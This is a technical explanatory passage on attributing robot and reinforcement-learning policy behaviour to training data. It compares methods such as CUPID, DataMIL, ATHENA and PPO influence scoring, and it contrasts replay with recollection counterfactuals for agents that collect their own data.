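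The box experiment used 80 demonstrations of sliding and 40 of picking up. Before testing, the researchers shifted the weight inside the box, which made sliding unreliable but was not visible to the camera. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. New policies trained after CUPID filtered or added data picked the box up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Selecting data with the quality measures did harm because they gave higher scores to sliding, which is smoother and more uniform, and the resulting policies kept sliding the box.

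In the third experiment the arm had to take a book off a shelf. If another book lay on top, it had to pull the target vertically so that the upper book would not fall. The 120 demonstrations showed:

- 60 single books in front of a white background, pulled horizontally
- 20 stacked books in front of a white background, pulled vertically
- 40 stacked books in front of a dark background, pulled vertically

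In the demonstrations, a white background usually appeared with a horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a second book lay on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. Removing some of these demonstrations weakened the false association and raised the success rate to 84%.

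A method called Demo-SCORE went wrong on the same data. It trains a classifier to tell states in successful rollouts from states in failed ones, then keeps demonstrations that resemble the successes. The failed rollouts contained stacked books, so the classifier learned to associate the stack with failure. Filtering on that basis removes the demonstrations that teach the arm to handle a stack.

These are the clearest cases so far of attribution finding a hidden cause of failure in a robot policy, but the experiments are small. A success rate of 84% in 25 trials means 21 successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 95%. The researchers also designed the faults themselves, so they knew what a good selection would look like.

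The selected data also helped a larger policy. Agia and colleagues filtered the rope and box data using small diffusion policies, then used it to fine-tune π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. π0 had already trained on a large, varied collection of robot data, but it still did not learn to ignore the bad demonstrations and performed much better without them.

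### Selecting data without running the robot

Rollouts on a real robot take time and can be dangerous. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2026) avoids them during data selection by measuring copying error instead. It needs a few demonstrations of the target task, and it scores other data by how much training on that data would reduce the policy's error in copying those demonstrations.

The scores come from fitting a linear datamodel to many retrained policies or, for larger policies, from differentiating through a whole training run with respect to each example's weight. Scores for individual steps were noisy, so steps were scored in groups, up to whole trajectories.

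Copying error can be good enough to rank training data even when it is too crude to predict whether a policy will succeed. Dass and colleagues tested it as a substitute for true success in MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. For a task that involves moving an object past a wall, they selected data once by true success in rollouts and once by copying error. Selecting by copying error led to only slightly lower success, and policies trained on the selected data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all the data.

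Across all 50 tasks, DataMIL performed 10% better than the best earlier methods. It also had the highest success rates in real-robot tests that drew on Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of recordings from many laboratories, including one test with a type of robot that did not appear in the pool. The most helpful and most harmful recordings often came from the same dataset or robot and looked alike, which explains why methods that select by visual similarity did worse.

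Unlike CUPID, DataMIL is mainly meant to find useful data for a new task in a large, mixed collection. It would probably not have found the brittle strategy in the box experiment. If the held-out demonstrations came from the original box, most would show successful slides, and more sliding demonstrations would help the policy copy them.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, also use a small validation set of good demonstrations. They leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. With $g$ as the gradient of a step's log-probability, scaled to length one, the score of a training step is

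$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')\cdot g(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the validation set. A high score means that learning this step would also help the policy with at least one validation step. They take the maximum because most validation steps are irrelevant to any given training step: a grasp reveals little about the quality of a reaching movement. They then average the scores over each trajectory and keep or drop it whole. When they selected single steps instead, they got many near-identical grasps and too few reaching movements.

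The main tests used a mix of successful and failed demonstrations. Each test below used ten successful demonstrations as the validation set, and the best competing method retrieved data similar to that set.

| Task | Training trajectories | Success with *Quality over Quantity* | Success with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a can, simulated | 100 successful, 100 failed | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Grasping a banana, real robot | 60 successful, 40 failed | 86.7% | 56.7% |

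In both tests, Lee and colleagues kept as many trajectories as there were successful ones. A developer would know that number only if the data were labelled, and could then just delete the failures. A third test was closer to a real attribution problem. From 80 recordings of a robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and gum, Lee and colleagues used the method to choose the half most useful for moving a banana, and the resulting policy succeeded 93.3% of the time.

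The method can also use rollouts as its validation set. For a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues collected 5 successful and 15 failed rollouts and subtracted the failure-based scores from the success-based ones. The filtered policy opened the cabinet more often than one trained on all the data. This makes the method similar to CUPID, but they did not directly compare the two on policy success. They showed only that taking the maximum over the validation set worked better than averaging over it in the banana task.

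### Fifty tasks at once

The computing time CUPID needs grows quickly with the size of the policy. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the GPU time for scoring 50 tasks' data for π0, a policy with 3.3 billion parameters, at about 8,055 hours. Their own method took 25.7 hours.

Most of ATHENA's saving comes from the structure of the gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal passed back from the output. ATHENA compresses each vector before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. It also keeps only the main directions of the compressed gradients when it approximates the inverse Hessian. Like CUPID, it needs rollouts, and it needs them for every task.

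When one policy learns many tasks, a demonstration can help one task and hurt another. Ranking all the demonstrations together works badly because scores from different tasks are not on the same scale. With six real-robot tasks of 120 demonstrations each, a single ranking that kept two thirds of the data retained 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, by its effect on its own task and by its effect on all the other tasks. It converts both ranks to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so a demonstration must rank well on both to score well.

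On the real robot, the policy trained on the selected two thirds of the data succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 60% for all the data and 50% for a random two thirds. Each policy had 25 trials on each of six tasks, so the selected data led to 102 successes and the full data to 90. That difference could be chance, but the advantage over random selection is more convincing.

In RoboTwin, a simulation benchmark with 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks, average success rates barely changed in familiar scenes, but the rates for individual tasks changed a lot. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the tasks.

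| Task | All data | 10% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe | 43 | 65 | 40 | 45 |
| Move a can to a pot | 19 | 10 | 40 | 48 |
| Put cans in a plastic box | 55 | 51 | 16 | 77 |
| Open a microwave | 60 | 41 | 53 | 57 |
| Pick up two bottles | 79 | 62 | 56 | 67 |
| Average of all 50 tasks | 43.4 | 44.7 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

Some of these changes are too erratic for data quality to explain. Success with the plastic box fell to 16% when a quarter of the data was removed, but rose to 77% when half was removed. Chance differences between training runs probably account for part of this. In scenes with randomised surroundings, removing a tenth of the data raised the average from 15.4% to 17.7%. For safety, the average matters less than drops on individual tasks, because a developer who removed data to raise the average could deploy a robot that had become worse at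 a dangerous task.

Xu and colleagues also found that a good demonstration can be harmful when combined with others in the dataset. Some people stacked bowls with the left arm first and others with the right. Both ways worked, but the policy sometimes mixed them, sent the robot's arms towards different bowls and stalled. Filtering the data for that task raised the success rate from 56% to 68%.

### What the rollouts leave out

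Scores based on a few rollouts are noisy. One reason is that CUPID weights every action in a rollout by the same return. If the arm grasps an object correctly but then drops it, the demonstrations that taught the good grasp get lower scores too. Such errors average out only over many rollouts. Agia and colleagues found that 25 to 50 rollouts were enough to rank the data in the two easier RoboMimic tasks, while "Transport" needed 50 to 100.

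Rare failures are a harder problem because they may not appear in the rollouts. If a policy fails once in 100 runs, 25 rollouts will contain no failure 78% of the time, and even 100 rollouts will contain none 37% of the time. The failures that matter most in a self-driving car are far rarer than one in 100. When the return is either 1 or −1, a missed grasp also counts the same as an injured person, so a developer concerned with safety would have to define the return differently.

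The conditions of the rollouts matter as much as their number. CUPID found the brittle strategy because the researchers ran the robot with the altered box. In the simplified example, if the robot had slid the box and succeeded in every rollout, the signs would have been reversed, with sliding getting 1/2 and picking up getting −1. Filtering would then have removed the demonstrations the robot later needed. Attribution can trace only the failures that occur during testing.

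Scoring demonstrations one at a time also ignores how they overlap. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that CUPID's ranking can select several near-duplicates and miss a demonstration that would complement them. CUPID adds up a demonstration's effects over all rollouts, while TUCO also accounts for how those effects vary between rollouts and favours demonstrations that are useful in ways the current selection does not cover. Zhu and colleagues used TUCO to choose simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones. In three real-robot tasks, success rates were 35 to 80 percentage points higher than with all the simulated data.

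All these methods filter the data and then train again. The scores do not change the policy already in the robot, whereas Li and colleagues edited the cup-placing arm's existing policy. This approach also does not save computation, because scoring a full dataset with CUPID takes about as much as training the policy, and DataMIL's estimates take several times as much as training on all the data.

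## What does influence mean when the agent collects its own data?

CUPID and the other methods for robots score demonstrations that people recorded before training began, so deleting one demonstration leaves the others unchanged. In online reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions determine what data it collects. Each experience then affects the final policy in two ways. Training on it changes the policy's parameters, which Liu and colleagues call the optimization effect. The changed policy then acts differently and collects different training data, which they call the sampling effect.

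The −7.63 figure for removing the junction car's accident in episode 435 covers only the first path, because the researchers kept all the later records. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes the same kind of feedback between a model and its data in search advertising, where a trained model's scores help determine which ads appear and therefore which reactions the system can learn from.

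### Three choices behind an influence score

Rege points out that studies use the word "influence" for different quantities, and that each study makes three separate choices.

- **What to remove.** It could be a whole trajectory, a record in a buffer, or what Rege calls an occurrence, meaning one observation at one moment in training. Two identical crashes in episodes 10 and 435 are different occurrences, because the car had learned different things by then.
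- **What happens to later data.** The study can keep them as recorded, let the changed agent collect new data, or do the latter for a limited time.
- **Which outcome to measure.** It could be the final policy's return, its choice in one state, or something else, such as an estimate of another policy's value.

The table applies these choices to some of the work described so far.

| Work | Removes | Later data | Outcome |
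|---|---|---|---|
| Junction car | One accident record | As recorded | Lead of one action over another |
| Gottesman and colleagues | One recorded step | Fixed dataset | Estimated value of a policy |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | Stored experiences | Fixed buffer | Agent's performance |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in an update | Collected anew | Stand-in for the final policy's return |
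| Rege | One occurrence | Collected anew | Any measure of the final policy |

Rege removes an occurrence by setting its learning weight to zero. The crash still happens and the episode still ends, but the car learns nothing from it.

### Replay and recollection

Let $\theta_t$ be the learner's parameters before round $t$, and $z_t$ what it observes in that round, including its own action. The learner updates by some rule

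$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, z_t, w_t)$$

where the weight $w_t$ is 1 in normal training and 0 if the learner ignores the round. The probabilities for $z_t$ depend on $\theta_t$ and on everything that has happened so far.

To measure the effect of round $t$, keep everything up to and including that round as recorded. Let $c$ be a possible sequence of later observations. Write $g_1(c)$ for the outcome if the learner uses round $t$ and then trains on $c$, and $g_0(c)$ for the outcome if it ignores round $t$ and then trains on the same $c$. The replay counterfactual uses the later data that the agent really recorded, $c^*$:

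$$\text{replay effect} = g_0(c^*) - g_1(c^*)$$

The recollection counterfactual lets each learner collect its own later data:

$$\text{recollection effect} = \sum_c Q_0(c)\,g_0(c) - \sum_c Q_1(c)\,g_1(c)$$

Here $Q_1(c)$ is the probability that a learner that used round $t$ later collects $c$, and $Q_0(c)$ is the same probability for a learner that ignored round $t$. Both effects follow the sign convention of the leave-one-out effect, so a negative number means removal lowers the outcome.

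Recollection draws new later data on both sides of the comparison, so the recorded data $c^*$ are only one possible draw. If the learner has no effect on its later data, as with a fixed dataset, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are equal and the recollection effect is the average replay effect.

### A lucky reward in a two-round bandit

A bandit is one of the simplest agents that collect their own data. In each round it chooses one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a reward. Rege uses two arms, arm 1 and arm 0, with rewards of 0 or 1. The learner's only parameter is $p$, the probability of choosing arm 1. The update acts on the log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

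$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_t) + \eta\, w_t r_t \times \begin{cases} 1/p_t & \text{after arm 1} \\ -1/(1-p_t) & \text{after arm 0} \end{cases}$$

A reward makes the chosen arm more likely, and a round without a reward changes nothing. Dividing by the chosen arm's probability gives unlikely arms larger updates, to make up for the learner trying them less often.

Suppose arm 1 gives a reward 20% of the time and arm 0 gives one 80% of the time. The learner starts at $p = 0.5$ with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$. In round 1 it chooses arm 1 and gets a lucky reward. In round 2 it chooses arm 0 and gets a reward again.

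With round 1 included, training goes as follows:

1. The log-odds rise from 0 to $0.5/0.5 = 1$, so $p$ becomes 0.7311.
2. Arm 0 now has a probability of 0.2689. Its reward moves the log-odds to $1 - 0.5/0.2689 = -0.859$, so $p$ ends at 0.2975.

If the learner ignores round 1, $p$ is still 0.5 when round 2 begins. The recorded reward from arm 0 then moves the log-odds to $-0.5/0.5 = -1$, and $p$ ends at 0.2689. According to replay, round 1 raised the final probability of arm 1 by 0.0286. The expected reward of the final policy is $0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, so round 1 changed it by about −0.017.

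Recollection fixes only round 1 and includes everything that could have followed it. A learner that used round 1 chooses arm 1 with probability 0.7311 and then gets a reward with probability 0.2, so the probability of both is 0.146. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

| Round 2 | Chance if round 1 is used | Final $p$ | Chance if round 1 is ignored | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
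| Arm 1 pays | 0.146 | 0.8434 | 0.100 | 0.7311 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.215 | 0.2975 | 0.400 | 0.2689 |
| No reward | 0.639 | 0.7311 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| Average | | 0.6542 | | 0.4307 |

On average, round 1 raised the final probability of arm 1 by about 0.224 and lowered the expected reward by about 0.134. This effect is almost eight times the replay figure, because the recorded second round happened to undo most of the damage. A learner misled by round 1 had only a 22% chance of choosing arm 0 and receiving a reward. The correction was large because arm 0 had become unlikely. In 64% of cases, there would have been no reward in round 2, and the whole effect of the lucky reward in round 1 would have remained.

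The gap between the two figures has two sources, which some algebra separates:

$$\text{recollection effect} = \sum_c Q_1(c)\,[g_0(c) - g_1(c)] + \sum_c [Q_0(c) - Q_1(c)]\,g_0(c)$$

The first sum is the replay effect averaged over everything the original learner might have collected. In the bandit, the average effect of round 1 is a rise of 0.170. The second sum covers the change in which data the learner collects, and adds the other 0.053. Most of the difference between 0.029 and 0.224 comes from relying on a single recorded future, but averaging replay over all possible futures would still miss about a quarter of the effect. Rege proves a matching formula for small changes in the weight of a round, the same kind of change that influence functions consider for a training example.

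### Effects with opposite signs

Replay and recollection can even give opposite answers about whether an experience raised or lowered the outcome. In Rege's example, $p$ starts at 1/4, and a reward from arm 1 in round 1 raises it to 1/2. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 almost always does. The second round has a learning rate above 1, so a single reward nearly determines which arm the learner prefers.

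Suppose the learning rate in round 2 is 1.5 and arm 0 gives a reward 90% of the time. If the learner pulls arm 1 in round 2 and gets a reward, a learner that used round 1 ends at $p = 0.953$. A learner that ignored round 1 ends at 0.993, because it started round 2 with a lower probability of arm 1, so the reward caused a larger update. On this log, round 1 seems to have lowered the probability of arm 1. Averaged over all the second rounds that the original learner could have had, the replay figure is still slightly negative, at −0.006.

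Under recollection, round 1 raised the final probability of arm 1 by 0.227. It raised the chance of choosing arm 1 in round 2 from 1/4 to 1/2, and whichever arm gives a reward in that round ends up with a probability of about 95% or more. For small changes in the weight, which Rege's theorem covers, the figures are −0.010 and +0.226 per unit of weight.

The example needs very large learning steps. Its arms are nearly equally good, so even the rise of 0.227 adds only about 0.02 to the expected reward. Rege informally explains the reversal by saying that a reward of zero corrects the learner, but such a reward has no effect under this update rule. The proof relies on a rewarded choice instead.

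### What replay cannot reveal

The recollection effect in the bandit was easy to calculate because the payout rates and the learner's choice probabilities were known. Rege proves that a developer cannot, in general, find it from replay alone, even with unlimited replay information. Such a developer would know the exact probability of every sequence of later data that the original learner might collect, and the outcome of replaying each sequence with any weight on the round in question.

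The proof constructs a family of two-round environments that replay cannot tell apart. The learner's state is a single number $\theta$. It is 0 after a normal first round and −1 if the learner ignores that round. In round 2, the environment returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}}$$

and otherwise returns 0. The learner's final state is whatever the environment returned, and this is also the outcome. Only the constant $\gamma$ differs between the environments.

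For the original learner, $\theta$ is 0, so round 2 is a fair coin toss whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay always gives an effect of zero, because the recorded result of round 2 fixes the outcome regardless of the weight on round 1. All the environments therefore look identical. But a learner that ignores round 1 has a 12% chance of getting a 1 if $\gamma$ is 2, and an 88% chance if $\gamma$ is −2. Removing round 1 therefore lowers the expected outcome by 0.38 when $\gamma$ is 2 and raises it by 0.38 when $\gamma$ is −2.

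An agent's logs don't record how the environment would respond to a learner that never ran. For example, a cautious self-driving car might produce the same logs in two towns whose pedestrians would react very differently to a bold car. Replaying those logs cannot reveal this difference, no matter how many times it is done.

### When logged data are enough

Rege also shows when logs do determine the recollection effect. The main condition is that the learner affects later data only through its actions. If $x$ is the situation the learner faces, $a$ its action and $r$ the reward, the probability of one round must have the form

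$$D(x \mid \text{past}) \times \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \times P(r \mid x, a, \text{past})$$

Only the middle factor, the policy, contains the learner's parameters. For any sequence of later data $c$ that the original learner could have collected, the two unknown factors cancel:

$$\frac{Q_0(c)}{Q_1(c)} = \prod_{s>t} \frac{\text{probability of action } a_s \text{ for the learner that ignored round } t}{\text{probability of action } a_s \text{ for the learner that used it}}$$

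A developer who knows the update rule and the action probabilities can compute this ratio without knowing how the environment works. Weighting the original learner's logs by the ratio then gives the averages for the learner that never ran. In the bandit, logs with arm 1 in round 2 get a weight of 0.5/0.7311 = 0.684, and logs with arm 0 get 0.5/0.2689 = 1.859. These weights change the chances of 0.146 and 0.215 in the table to 0.100 and 0.400. The developer must also be able to work out the outcome of any final policy from the logs, which is possible here because they reveal the payout rates.

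Many simulators meet the main condition because the next state depends on the car's actions, not on the parameters that produced them. The condition would fail if the training software chose new routes based on the car's current parameters, using a rule the developer did not know. Rege proves that when situations or rewards depend on the learner in an unknown way, even complete knowledge of the original learner's data is not enough.

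Weighting also requires overlap, meaning the original learner could have collected any data the changed learner might collect. The finished junction car always takes the action with the highest value, so its logs would contain no case of driving straight on at the point where it now brakes and steers left, and weighting cannot supply one. A car that sometimes tries other actions at random provides some overlap.

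Even when all these conditions hold, estimating the effect may take an impractical amount of data. The formula averages over many runs with the same history up to round $t$, but a real training run usually happens once. The ratios also multiply, so if the changed learner is 5% more likely to take each of 200 recorded actions, that log gets a weight of about 17,000. A handful of such logs can dominate the estimate.

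### Short windows and small steps

A compromise is to let the changed learner affect its data for only a limited number of rounds. In Rege's version, the learner that ignored round $t$ collects its own data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, the data follow the original learner's probabilities, but the changed learner still trains on them. Setting $L = 0$ gives the average replay effect, and setting $L$ to cover all the remaining rounds gives full recollection.

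For small changes in the weight of round $t$, the error of a window of length $L$ is at most

$$B \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} S_s\,\Delta_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1} \rho_u$$

where $T$ is the last round and

- $B$ limits how much the weight of round $t$ moves the parameters;
- $\rho_u$ limits how much round $u$ magnifies a difference in parameters, with values below 1 meaning that the difference shrinks;
- $S_s$ limits how strongly the data in round $s$ respond to the parameters;
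- $\Delta_s$ limits how much the expected outcome depends on what happens in round $s$.

If each later round shrinks differences by a tenth and the other limits are constant, a window of 22 rounds lowers the bound by about 90% in a long training run. If the rounds magnify differences instead, the largest terms come at the end of training, so the bound gives little reason to use a short window. A developer would need to know these limits to choose $L$, and those limits are much harder to establish for a large neural network than for a bandit.

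A small learning rate also brings replay and recollection closer together. Rege proves this for the two-armed bandit when $p$ stays between $c$ and $1-c$. If the outcome is the final $p$, the learning rate is a constant $\eta$ and $n$ rounds remain, the gap between recollection and average replay is at most

$$\frac{n^2\eta^2}{16c^3}$$

The replay effect is at most $\eta/(4c)$, so halving the learning rate halves this limit. It also quarters the limit on the gap, but that limit grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $c = 0.25$, the replay effect is at most 0.001. The limit on the gap is 0.0004 with 10 rounds left, but 0.04 with 100 rounds left, which is 40 times the limit on the replay effect. These are worst-case limits, and the real gap may be much smaller, but a small learning rate alone does not make replay safe to use over a long training run.

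### How much the sampling effect matters in practice

Liu and colleagues tested whether the sampling effect matters for neural network policies. They calculated influence scores with and without a term for it, and compared both with the results of actual retraining, in which the changed agent collected new data for the later stages. The term made almost no difference for two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. For Ant, the rank correlation between the scores and the retraining results was 0.192 with the term and 0.191 without it. For HalfCheetah, it was 0.218 either way.

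In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the correlation was 0.69 with the term and 0.46 without it. They link the contrast to FrozenLake's learning rate, which was 50 times higher than the robots', and to the much weaker curvature of its loss. The difference in FrozenLake is uncertain, since the standard errors of the two correlations were 0.04 and 0.16.

The robot results are weak evidence that developers can ignore the sampling effect. The tests covered only two consecutive rounds of data collection and training, so a removed record could affect newly collected data just once. Both sets of scores also failed to predict most of what happened in retraining, with correlations of about 0.2. Liu and colleagues removed 4,096 of the robots' records at a time and averaged 32 retraining runs for each group so that chance differences between runs would not hide the effects. They do not establish when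 the sampling effect becomes the larger of the two.

### Two meanings of "as if it had never happened"

The usual goal of unlearning is a policy that behaves as if the removed experience had never happened. For an agent that collects its own data, this could mean the policy that results from replay or one that results from recollection. In the two-round bandit, replay without the lucky reward always gives a policy with $p = 0.269$. Recollection gives $p = 0.731$ with probability 10%, $p = 0.269$ with probability 40%, and $p = 0.5$ with probability 50%.

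Replay and recollection could also produce very different driving policies. When training was replayed without the accident in episode 435, the resulting junction car would go straight with the throttle open. Under recollection, the car would probably have kept trying that action, left the road in a later episode and learned from that crash instead. Nobody has run this comparison, but the accident may well matter less under recollection than under replay, the reverse of what happens in the bandit. If the owner of the footage asked for its removal, replay would therefore produce the dangerous policy, but recollection might not.

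Replay suits a developer who wants to repair a policy using the data on file. It can leave traces of the removed experience, though, because a policy shaped by that experience collected the later data. The household robot had this problem when one user corrected habits that another had taught it. Recollection avoids these traces but requires new interaction, which for a real car could mean repeating dangerous mistakes.

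Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, describe a similar division in definitions of data deletion. Their own definition, deletion-as-control, resembles replay. It compares the system after deletion with one that received the same messages from everyone else but none from the person who left. If Bob copied Alice's posts to a public bulletin board, his copies may stay after she deletes hers. The stricter definition, deletion-as-confidentiality, is closer to recollection and requires that nobody can tell whether Alice ever took part. No public bulletin board could meet this requirement, because others can read her posts before she deletes them.

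*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) uses the recollection meaning. Its definition replaces the deleted user with a dummy user from the start, and later users respond to the policies they would then have encountered. The method can often reuse the existing training run, but otherwise the system has to rerun some of the later episodes.

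## How is influence estimated while an agent is still training?

Measuring a recollection effect directly would require retraining the agent on newly collected data for each experience of interest. Recent methods instead estimate influence from the gradients of a single training run. Hu and colleagues score each experience by its effect within one round of training, while Liu and colleagues track that effect through several rounds. Both work with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for online reinforcement learning.

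### Rounds, advantages and limited updates

In each round of PPO, the agent acts with its current policy and stores the steps in a rollout buffer, which held 2,048 steps in Hu and colleagues' control tasks. It then updates the policy over several passes through the buffer and starts the next round with an empty one.

To decide which actions to encourage, PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. The advantage estimate $\hat A$ compares what followed an action with that value. In its simplest form, it is

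$$\hat A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the junction car uses PPO and the critic values its current state at 40. The car brakes and steers left, receives a reward of 0.9 and reaches a state that the critic values at 45. With a discount factor of 0.98, the advantage is 0.9 + 44.1 − 40 = 5, so PPO makes this action more likely. If the critic had valued the new state at 35, the advantage would have been −4.8, and PPO would have made the action less likely. In practice PPO combines estimates over several steps, but an inaccurate critic can still give an action's advantage the wrong sign.

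PPO also limits how far one round can move the policy. Let $q$ be the probability of the recorded action under the policy being trained, divided by its probability when the agent collected the record. For each record, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(q\hat A,\ \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $q$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action that had a probability of 0.5, a record with a positive advantage stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.6. A record with a negative advantage stops at 0.4.

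### Scoring the records of one round

The buffer stays fixed while PPO learns from it in each round, so Hu and colleagues measure only how a record affected the updates of its own round. They apply TracIn with two target functions. For each target function $f$, they take the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the record's PPO objective.

The first is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, which helps to explain why an agent came to behave in a certain way. The second is a stand-in for return:

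$$f_{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big]$$

The target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. It is averaged over steps the agent collected with the policy from the start of the round, so the buffer can supply them and the agent needs no extra rollouts. A positive score means that training on the record raised the target, so the score has the opposite sign to the leave-one-out effect.

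When Hu and colleagues use the scores to filter data, they compute the gradients only once, at the start of the round. There the formula takes a simple form. The gradient of record $i$ is $g_i = \hat A_i \nabla \log \pi(a_i|s_i)$, and the gradient of $f_{\text{return}}$ is the average of these same gradients over the buffer, so

$$\text{score}(z_i) = g_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

A record gets a negative score when it pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the buffer's average. For example, five records might come from one state in which a car brakes or accelerates with equal probability. Four correctly favour braking, and each raises the log-odds of braking by 0.5. The fifth has a wrong advantage estimate and lowers them by 0.5. The average change is 0.3, so the four correct records each score 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the wrong one scores −0.15. If three of the five were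 wrong, the average would be −0.1, and the two correct records would get the negative scores.

The method therefore depends on most of the learning signal being right. Hu and colleagues saw a case where it probably wasn't. They retrained single rounds without the negatively scored records, which usually raised the return. In round 9 of a simulated highway task, however, ordinary PPO was already getting worse, and removing those records made the result even worse.

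### Wrong advantage estimates

In the tests, the most harmful records had advantage estimates that didn't match the agent's progress towards the goal. In the FrozenLake grid world, these records included moves away from the goal with positive estimates and moves towards it with negative ones. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of a room, the agent moved away from the goal and still received positive estimates.

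Hu and colleagues checked this in FrozenLake by averaging the returns of many trajectories to get a better estimate of each advantage. Many of the lowest-scored records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors. The records accurately described the agent's steps and rewards, but the critic's estimates made them harmful. A developer who inspected only the recorded states, actions and rewards could therefore miss the problem.

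Filtering records directly by wrong advantages, without influence scores, worked about as well as influence-based filtering in FrozenLake. In MiniGrid it did worse than ordinary PPO, possibly because the agent rarely visited the same state often enough for a reliable average. Another simple rule gives more weight to records where the critic's prediction error is larger. It sped up learning in FrozenLake but slowed it in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

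### How a driving policy learned to slow down

Researchers can use the other target to trace how a single behaviour forms. In the highway task, the agent earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions. Hu and colleagues chose a state in which the car was close behind another vehicle and tracked which records most raised the probability of the action "slower" in that state. They found three phases.

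1. At first, the most influential records simply paired "slower" with a positive advantage or another action with a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
2. Later, the most influential records also came from similar situations, in which the car was following another vehicle closely.
3. As learning levelled off, most scores fell to near zero and noise dominated the ranking.

They measured the change by comparing the scores of records with similar states. These scores often differed greatly in the first phase but became much closer in the second. The same pattern appeared in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum.

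In the first phase, the policy could brake behind another car without having learned that the distance matters. The influential records would reveal this, unlike a test of braking alone. However, the analysis covers only two tasks, and its similarity measure comes from the fully trained network.

### Filtering every round

Iterative influence-based filtering uses the scores to select training data. After collecting each buffer, it scores the records, discards a chosen share of those with negative scores, and trains on the rest. The improved policy then collects the next buffer.

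In six control tasks with three random seeds each, the method needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds to match ordinary PPO, and 29% to 72% less time to match PPO's best return. Scoring a buffer took at most a quarter of a second. Discarding random records instead made training worse than using all of them, so the gains did not come from having less data.

The next table gives the average reduction in training rounds from discarding different percentages of the records with negative scores.

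| Share of negative records discarded | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Discarding everything was best in MiniGrid by this measure, but in LunarLander it lost more than two thirds of the benefit. It also tended to make training less stable and lower the final return. One reason is that the effects of single records do not simply add up when hundreds are discarded at once. Hu and colleagues chose the best share to discard for each task after comparing the results, so the 20% to 67% range describes tuned runs. A developer with a new task would also have to search for a good share.

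### Following a record through later rounds

A record's score from one round can misrepresent its long-term effect. Liu and colleagues give examples from LunarLander in which a record that steadied the spacecraft looked harmful at first but improved the policy several rounds later. They also found that one-round scores tend to overrate steps from late in an episode.

Their method, RL-IF, estimates the effect of removing one use of a record from one update and letting the agent collect its later data anew:

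$$\text{effect} = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the final policy's parameters, and $\tilde\theta_T$ is the parameters it would have had without that use. The target $f$ is the negative of $f_{\text{return}}$, now measured on data from the final policy, so a negative score still marks a harmful record. For small changes and exact advantages, the effect is approximately the return the final policy would lose if the record were removed.

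The estimate tracks a small displacement $\Delta$ of the parameters. Removing record $z$ from an update on $b$ records with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

where $\ell$ is the PPO loss. Later updates change this displacement. Each update in a later round turns the old displacement into a new one:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

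The first term is the optimisation effect. The matrix $A = I - \frac{\eta}{b}H$, where $H$ is the sum of the records' Hessians, describes how an update on the same data shrinks or magnifies the displacement. SGD-influence uses the same factor for fixed datasets.

The second term is the sampling effect. The displacement at the start of the round, $\Delta_{\text{start}}$, changes the policy that collects the data, and so changes how likely each record $x$ in that round was:

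$$B = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla \ell(\theta, x)\,\nabla \log P(x|\theta_{\text{start}})^\top$$

Multiplying the last factor by the displacement gives the relative change in the probability of $x$. The formula therefore gives more weight to the gradients of records that would have become more common, and less to the gradients of records that would have become rarer. At the end of training, the score is $\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\Delta_T$.

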